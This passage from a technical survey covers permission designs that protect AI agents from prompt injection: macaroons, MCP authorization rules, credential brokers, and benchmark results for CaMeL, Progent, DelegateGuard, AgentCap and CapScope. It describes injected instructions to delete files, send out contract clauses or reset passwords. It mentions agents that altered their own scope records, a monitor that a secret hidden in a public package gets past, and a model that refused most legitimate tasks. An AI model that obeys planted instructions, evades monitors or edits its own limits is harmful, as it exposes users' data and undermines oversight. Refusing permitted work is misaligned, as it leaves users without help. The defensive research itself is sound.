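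The converter can add a restriction because it has $s_3$, the key for the next step. For example, it could limit the macaroon to its own network address, so that a thief elsewhere could not use it. It would need $s_2$ to remove the time limit, but it never received $s_2$ and can't calculate it from $s_3$. If it deleted the time limit from the list and kept $s_3$, the service would calculate $s_2$, find that the two signatures differ and refuse the request. Adding "time before 18:00" wouldn't help, because every restriction must hold and the earlier deadline would still apply. The scheme depends on the agent software keeping $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ to itself.

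A restriction can also require proof from another service. The agent software could require recent proof that a malware scanner has examined the request, or that a particular person is logged in. This proof is also a macaroon and may last only seconds. To make a permission revocable, a restriction can require fresh proof from a service that tracks cancelled permissions. The storage service can also keep its own list of cancelled macaroons, or issue ones that expire quickly.

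Only the storage service can verify these macaroons, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could create an unrestricted macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older, certificate-based systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024), however, lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, and describes the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked.

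The converter can also keep a copy of the contract or send it to someone else. The restrictions control requests to the storage service but don't affect data that has already left it.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes that an agent request permission for a task before using any tools. In its example, an agent asked to summarize quarterly reports receives permission to read one folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the server refuses because the agent has no permission to delete anything.

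The example assumes that the agent asked for its permissions before it read the report. If it can ask again afterwards, something other than the agent has to decide whether to grant the new request. Semgrep also proposes a gradual transition during which servers would still accept calls without these permissions, so a misled agent could leave them out during that time.

### Identifying the requester

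A helper that must keep broad access can instead check who is calling it. On a shared computer, this means controlling which local programs can call it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a local server communicate through standard input and output, so that only the program that started the server can access it. A server that uses HTTP should require a token or use a channel with restricted access.

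These checks keep other programs from using the converter, but they don't limit which files the agent can convert with it. To set that limit, the converter must be able to distinguish the agent from the developer. NVIDIA recommends running agent tools under their own user account where possible. The converter could then get the agent's account from the operating system and refuse files that account isn't allowed to open.

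A helper that serves customers at other companies may know which customer is asking and still use the wrong customer's access. Suppose a company converts documents that its customers keep with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that the company can use, and gives the company the role's name. The name isn't secret, so another customer could submit it as their own. The company would then use its legitimate access to read the first customer's documents for the second.

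AWS's *The confused deputy problem* recommends preventing this with an *external ID*, which the company assigns to each customer and includes in requests it makes for that customer. Suppose the first customer's ID is 12345 and the second's is 67890. The first customer sets its role to admit the company only when the request includes 12345. If the second customer submits the first customer's role name, the company's request includes 67890, and AWS refuses it.

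AWS does not treat the external ID as a secret, because a customer who learns another customer's ID still can't change which ID the company sends. The company has to generate the IDs itself so that no two customers have the same one. AWS also advises the company to test each new role without the ID, and to store the role only if access is denied. AWS's own services attach similar information when they act for a customer, so the owner of a storage area can refuse requests made on behalf of other accounts.

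The external ID distinguishes customers, but all of one customer's agents share it. If an agent allowed to read only contracts asks for the payroll file, the company sends the correct ID and AWS still grants whatever the role permits. The hotel-chain credential in Baig and colleagues' experiments was too broad in the same way.

### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth, a web standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without the person's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision released on 28 July 2026, requires agent software to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other server. A dishonest converter therefore can't use the agent's token at the company's payroll server if the payroll server makes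 this check.

The rules also forbid an MCP server from forwarding the agent's token to another service. If the converter needs to fetch the contract from cloud storage, it must use a separate token issued for that purpose. With a forwarded token, the storage service might wrongly assume that the converter had already checked the request, and its logs might show the wrong requester. But the separate token may allow far more access than the agent is entitled to, and the ban on forwarding doesn't prevent this, so the converter still has to check each request against the agent's permissions.

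MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" for a more specific problem. Some MCP servers are proxies that use one identity at another company's service for every program that calls them. After a user approves the proxy once, that service may skip its approval screen for later requests. A malicious program can then gain access through the proxy without the user's knowledge. To prevent this, the proxy must ask the user to approve each calling program separately before contacting the other service. Its approval page must name the program, list the permissions it requests and show where its credentials will go.

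None of this protects the converter in the opening example. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, the settings they receive at startup. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that the revision would make the latest version of OAuth mandatory, but the specification says only that HTTP servers that support authorization "should" follow its rules.

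An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. If its token doesn't cover an operation, the server can reply with the permissions the operation needs. The agent software should then request a new token that covers both these and the earlier permissions. This spares users from approving the same permission twice, but it expands the agent's authority, which under Gallo's rule could only shrink. A user or an authorization server can refuse the request for a larger token.

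The July revision also removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a converter that handles a long job over several calls now gives the agent a label for the job. The agent sends this label back with each later call. A server must not accept the label as proof of identity, and should tie it to the user who started the job. If the server checks only the user, two agents working for the same user could still interfere with each other's jobs.

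Another change puts the tool's name in a header, a short field outside the main message, so that a gateway can approve or block calls without reading the whole message. A header that names the conversion tool doesn't show which file the agent is asking to convert. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore control which tools the agent can call, but per-call authorization such as ScopeGate's requires the values in the message. SC Media also reports a warning from the internet company Akamai that a mismatch between the header and the message can let calls bypass security controls.

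How much these rules help depends on who follows them. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up, and Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the latest revision leaves more of the enforcement to developers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out that a single deployment can also involve several MCP servers, several services that issue tokens, and the databases behind them. A correct check at one connection doesn't identify the original requester to the next. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list agent identity among the priorities for future releases.

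### Whether identity is enough

*After the identity fix*, a 2026 SC Media commentary by Nik Kale, raises an objection to all identity checks. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to an attacker's and triggers a password reset. Its credentials are valid, narrow and short-lived, and every tool can verify that it is acting for the user, even though the user asked only for a summary.

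Kale proposes sending evidence of the user's request with each call. When the user makes a request, ordinary software calculates a short code from the request and the operation it calls for, and signs the result. Each tool verifies the signature and checks that it is about to perform the stated operation. In the contract example, the operation would be a conversion, so a call to change an email address would fail.

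The signed record would also have to name contract.pdf, because if it listed only "convert a document", a misled agent could still convert another file. Something also has to translate the user's words into a list of operations. That is easy for "convert this contract" but hard for "deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox", where the right actions depend on text that nobody has read yet. If a language model does the translating, it should do so before it sees any untrusted material, and even then it could misunderstand the user.

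For serious actions, Kale recommends a second safeguard, in which the agent prepares a draft and a separate tool carries it out after checking the session state. Some of Baig and colleagues' agents altered the record of their own scope, so Kale goes too far in writing that the session state, unlike a model, cannot be wrong. Checking that a draft is recent wouldn't stop an injected draft, which would also be recent. The second step adds real protection if it compares the draft with the signed request, or shows the draft to a person who knows what they asked for.

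The powerbox avoids much of this difficulty because the user's selection is direct evidence of what the user wants. The objection is strongest where an agent has to choose its own inputs and actions. Limited authority can reduce the damage from a wrong choice there, but it does not show that the choice was right.

### Keeping credentials in a broker

Suppose the developer also wants the agent to put the converted contract in a company archive, which requires an access key. If the key is in the agent's sandbox, any hostile code that runs there can steal it. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those a task needs, ideally through a *credential broker*, a program outside the sandbox that issues short-lived tokens on demand.

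A stricter broker keeps all credentials out of the sandbox. It offers a short list of named operations, such as "add this text to the contracts archive". The agent sends the text, and the broker adds the key, contacts the archive and returns only the result. OpenSSH's monitor protects its private key in the same way. An administrator can replace the key in the broker without changing any of the agents.

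A broker that attached the key to any message the agent wrote would hide the key but still give the agent nearly all of the key's power, since the agent could send the archive a request to delete every contract. If the agent could also choose the destination, the broker might send the key to a stranger. The named operation prevents both problems because the broker's own code fixes the destination and the action.

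A broker is a privileged helper, so it can become a confused deputy. It must check which agent is calling, because an agent allowed to archive contracts might not be allowed to archive personnel files. Even if its checks are perfect, it will archive an incomplete contract if the converter left out a clause. A broker also collects many secrets in one program, so a bug in it is more serious. It protects a secret only if the sandbox has no other copy, for example in an environment variable or a settings file.

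### The patterns compared

These patterns can work together. For example, a user could pick the contract, a sandboxed converter could receive it as an open file, and a broker could archive the result.

| Pattern | What is passed | Who checks | How access ends | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | Name of a file | Operating system, against the converter's permissions | Administrator reduces the converter's access | Every file the converter can open |
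| Open file | Descriptor | Operating system, when the agent opens the file | Converter closes the file or exits | The converter's other access |
| Open file with Capsicum | Descriptor with listed operations | Operating system, at each use | Converter closes the file or exits | Files a misled agent can open; bad output |
| Powerbox or portal | File the user selected | User, by choosing | Converter exits, or the user removes a remembered permission | Wrong selections; overly broad folders |
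| Macaroon | Token with added restrictions | Service that issued it | Expiry, cancellation list or lack of fresh proof | A stolen token within its limits; data already read |
| Token for one MCP server | Token naming that server | That server | Expiry, or refusal to renew | The server's own access to other services |
| AWS external ID | Customer's ID, sent by the helper | AWS, against the customer's rule | Customer changes the role | Differences between one customer's agents |
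| Signed request | Record of the user's request and the operation | Tool that performs the operation | End of the session | Vague requests; values missing from the record |
| Credential broker | Request for a named operation | Broker | Administrator disables the operation or replaces the key | Misuse of permitted operations; bugs in the broker |

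## Tests of limited-authority designs on AI agents

Several research groups have built limited-authority designs for AI agents and measured how well they work. Like ScopeGate, most check each call the model proposes against permissions the model can't change.

### How researchers score a design

Most tests report at least two figures, because a design that blocked every call would stop every attack but be useless. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Surapani and colleagues want tests to also measure wrongly refused calls, demands on the user and added time. They note that the field has no agreed criteria.

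Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings, each with its own legitimate tasks and attacker goals. In an attack test, the agent works on one task and reads hostile text written to achieve one of the attacker goals. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the number of task-goal pairs in each setting.

| Setting | Legitimate tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
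|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The workspace setting supplies 59% of the pairs, so an overall score mostly reflects tasks involving email, calendars and files. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so the two scores don't add up to 100%.

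AgentDojo has several known weaknesses. One, noted in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that the hostile text sometimes replaces information the task needs. In one case it overwrites the bill the user wants to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack fails the task.

The standard attacks are also fixed, so they don't adapt to the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that do. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got past it.

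Newer models can make defences hard to evaluate. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, so adding one could not improve the result. The researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's immunity. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because the setting looked like a security test.

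### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives an example in which the agent must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and no outside content. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
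2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the address, a *quarantined* model reads the chat messages and returns one. This model can't call tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it, and tracks these labels as the program uses the value.
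5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the argument values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Hostile text in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the channel. But the text could lead the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives another case, in which the plan is to answer a stranger's email using the user's private notes. A misled quarantined model copies the notes into the reply, and the plan sends it. CaMeL labels data to catch such cases. Its designers call the labels capabilities, although the labels don't give access to a resource.

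According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure in the early AgentDojo tests than defences that filtered tools or marked untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. That loss looks larger in later tests. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models.

### What CaMeL's successors changed

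CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it, so a long job may fail near the end. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a company requires the incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer, CaMeLoT maps the paths the program could take, searches for one that skips the approval, and returns any it finds to the planner for repair. Its map simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

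Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent calls another. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary inside its instruction, which the notification agent treated as trusted. Hostile text from the database therefore reached the notification agent's planner, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

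The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers turned off the policy functions, so these figures measure only the effect of separating plan from data.

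The researchers tested both designs on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark. Individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add the output format to every tool's description.

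*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary desktop applications. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the applications, the system completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Hostile content on the screen could still influence which planned branch the agent followed.

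### MiniScope and Progent: permissions fitted to the task

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent. MiniScope and Progent can instead protect existing agents by checking their tool calls.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that services such as Gmail already define. Each OAuth permission, or *scope*, covers a group of operations, and MiniScope treats scopes that cover more operations as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the least sensitive set of scopes that permits it. The user must approve any new scope. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

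The tests of MiniScope combined the permission structures of ten real applications with requests written by a language model. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When language models chose the permission scopes instead, the commercial models found the smallest sufficient set for 70–83% of requests and the open models for 20–34%.

MiniScope found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

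These tests measured how narrow the permissions were, not how many attacks succeeded. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that a task may have no single smallest scope of permissions. Two scopes can each be sufficient without either containing the other. Which one MiniScope selects then depends on the weights its designers assigned.

Progent works at a finer level. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that cover argument values as well as tools, so a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $P$ be the set of calls the current policy allows and $P'$ the set under the proposed policy. Ordinary software determines whether

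$$P' \subseteq P.$$

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow a task's authority. Any other change must be approved by a person or by a fixed setting that either grants or refuses it. Allowing expansions relaxes Gallo's rule, under which a task's authority could only shrink. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 1.0% against one using Progent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers had set Progent to approve every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the low rates came from the policies the model wrote and not from the approval step. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

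### DelegateGuard: permissions tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where one agent gives part of a job to another. In its example, a user asks an orchestrating agent to summarize a confidential contract, and a second agent formats the summary. Trusted software outside the model turns the user's request into a *grant*, and the orchestrator can pass only a narrower grant to the second agent.

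| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarize the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential contract clauses | Confidential contract clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |

A grant also limits how many more times its holder may delegate. If $L$, $O$ and $S$ are the permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and $d$ is the remaining number of delegations, then a child grant $c$ from parent $p$ must satisfy

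$$L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p,$$

and its purpose must fall within the parent's. Suppose the contract contains text telling the formatting agent to send clauses to an outside address. DelegateGuard refuses because the address isn't among the permitted destinations. If the user cancels the task, the formatting agent's grant ends too.

The first tests of DelegateGuard covered five office workflows, with 45 attacks and 45 matching legitimate actions. It blocked all the attacks and none of the legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues say this only confirms that the program follows its own rules, because each attack broke a rule by design. They also ran it on 517,401 real Enron emails, but it looked only at labels and destinations, so this was a test of scale.

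In a more informative test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked through the tasks over several turns. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. Those nine leaks were all in the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The model completed all 45 legitimate runs.

Proposition 1 explains these leaks. It concerns any monitor that checks the actor, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not the content or amount of data. If such a monitor lets an agent send something to a place outsiders can read, the agent can also send a secret there under the same description, because the monitor can't distinguish the secret from the harmless message. A build service allowed to publish packages to a public registry has this problem, since checking the destination would not stop an agent from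 hiding a password in a package. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities have a similar limit when an adversary influences what a deputy writes to a place it is already allowed to use.

The proposition is that a leak is possible. It doesn't include a probability, and it assumes that the secret can travel under permitted labels. In the tests with adaptive attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. Trusted labels would stop some of these leaks, but not where the task itself permits sending sensitive data to a public destination.

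The proposition proves only where narrowing permissions is not enough, although Tran-Truong and colleagues write that it shows exactly where narrowing them is enough. Their separate argument that DelegateGuard prevents other violations depends on a correct first grant, correct labels and every action passing through the monitor.

A simple list of allowed destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against adaptive attacks, with each letting 3 of 26 succeed. In ten further cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions, while the list permitted them. Each check took 1–2 microseconds.

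### AgentCap: a new permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) gives the agent no lasting permissions. A policy engine checks each proposed call and, if the call is allowed, issues a signed token for that action and resource. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to an MCP server. An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but the delegated token must cover the same action and resource and can't allow more time or uses, much as a macaroon's holder can only add restrictions.

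Before issuing a token, the engine checks several things:

- The agent has stated a purpose that the policy permits for this tool.
- The agent already has the tokens for any required earlier step, such as reading the account balance.
- The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent has.
- Sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come only from untrusted material.
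- The agent's trust score is high enough.

AgentCap checks where a sensitive value came from, whereas Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate compares the value with a fixed list. If the user names a payee, the agent can pay them even if the same name appears in a hostile document, but AgentCap refuses if the name appears only in the document.

The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refused or abnormal call, so three in a row reduce it to 0.274. The agent loses all its permissions when the score falls below 0.3.

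Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | −5.9 points |

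Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to produce a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a value the policy didn't protect or a source it didn't mark as untrusted. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The researchers ran each condition once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. They wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand and froze them before the tests, so they couldn't adjust the rules to fit the results. But they had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. A company can't read its users' requests in advance, so AgentCap might refuse more legitimate calls in ordinary use.

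### Security against task completion

The utility a design loses depends heavily on how much the user has left open. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks into three kinds: those where the user specifies everything ("change my address to" a stated address), leaves out a detail ("pay the bill in this file"), or leaves the action open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the other two kinds.

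Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of task, partly because its policies for open-ended tasks often limited the agent to read-only tools. This restriction keeps an attacker from changing anything, but it can also prevent the agent from doing the tasks on the user's list. The user's instructions and the attacker's both reach the agent as text in a document, so a strict rule blocks both.

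Asking the user can recover some of the lost tasks, but it causes interruptions like those in MiniScope's simulation. CaMeL's smaller losses with the strongest models suggest that better planning also helps. A lower utility score can also reflect behavior that users want. Many people would want an agent to stop before paying an account that appears only in an emailed bill, but stopping counts as a failure on a benchmark that requires the payment.

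### Three objections

Critics object that policies are hard to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text could lead the model to loosen them. Progent's approval step prevents such loosening if the approver is careful.

DelegateGuard's tests support the first point. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Tools can find some mistakes, as when AgentCap's policy checker found a permission that was impossible to obtain because the rules both required and prohibited the same combination of tokens. But no checker can determine what a user meant to allow. These studies also measure the running time of a check far more precisely than the time people spend writing policies.

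Permitted calls can also do harm. MiniScope doesn't stop a misled agent from making extra calls within an approved scope, and Proposition 1 describes a leak through an approved destination. The designers reply that permission checks should be combined with other defences, such as content checks. In DelegateGuard's tests, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but agents then completed only 20% of the legitimate workflows. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend content checks specifically for destinations that outsiders can see.

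The third objection is that designers mostly test their own work. Outside tests of CaMeL and Progent have produced worse results than the designers reported. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent maintained utility, but Ma and colleagues measured utility losses of up to 7 points and an attack success rate of 7.7% on GPT-4o mini under adaptive attacks. Suresh and Gao found that agents using GPT-4o completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks with Progent and 78.4% with AgentCap, but they had an interest in the comparison.

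Even the outside tests aren't fully independent. Ma and several colleagues designed another of the ten defences they compared. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also worked on multi-CaMeL and the desktop version. DelegateGuard and AgentCap are so new that their designers' results are the main evidence for them.

### Whether the tests include real helpers

AgentDojo's bank and email service are simulations. Shi and colleagues moved them onto MCP servers and connected real agent software, but the services remained simulated. The desktop tests used real applications, and one task was to install a browser extension, but that task measured only whether the agent could complete the installation.

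The test closest to a real helper evaluated CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) had agents repair five small Python projects using a live command line and pytest, which runs a project's tests. Under an orchestrator, one agent ran the tests, another edited the code and a third checked the result. Before any agent read the project's files, a model proposed permissions based on the user's request and the file names. CapScope then gave each agent only some of those permissions, so the agent running the tests couldn't edit the code. The researchers placed hostile instructions in the project and compared four arrangements, with 75 runs each.

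| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full access | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One general policy for all agents | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for all agents, written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

Separate permissions made the largest difference, but the runs took more than twice as long. Part of the delay came from extra model turns, because agents often repeated refused calls. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initial permissions did not allow the agent to edit the necessary file. The test used one model and small projects, so larger jobs might reveal more missing permissions.

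CapScope controls whether an agent may start pytest, but not what pytest does next. Pytest loads code from the project, and that code runs with the same access as pytest. Bouras and colleagues therefore say a sandbox is still necessary.

None of these tests used a real package installer, document converter or build service to handle the tool call. They show that software can often stop an agent from requesting something outside its permissions, but not what happens when a helper uses its own broader access to carry out a permitted request. MiniScope explicitly assumes that each service behaves as described, and a converter that follows a reference to another file would break that assumption.

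A test of this problem would give a converter access to files that the agent can't open, ask it to convert documents that refer to those files, and check whether the files' contents appear in the output. It would also need documents with legitimate references, to measure how many useful conversions the defence blocked.
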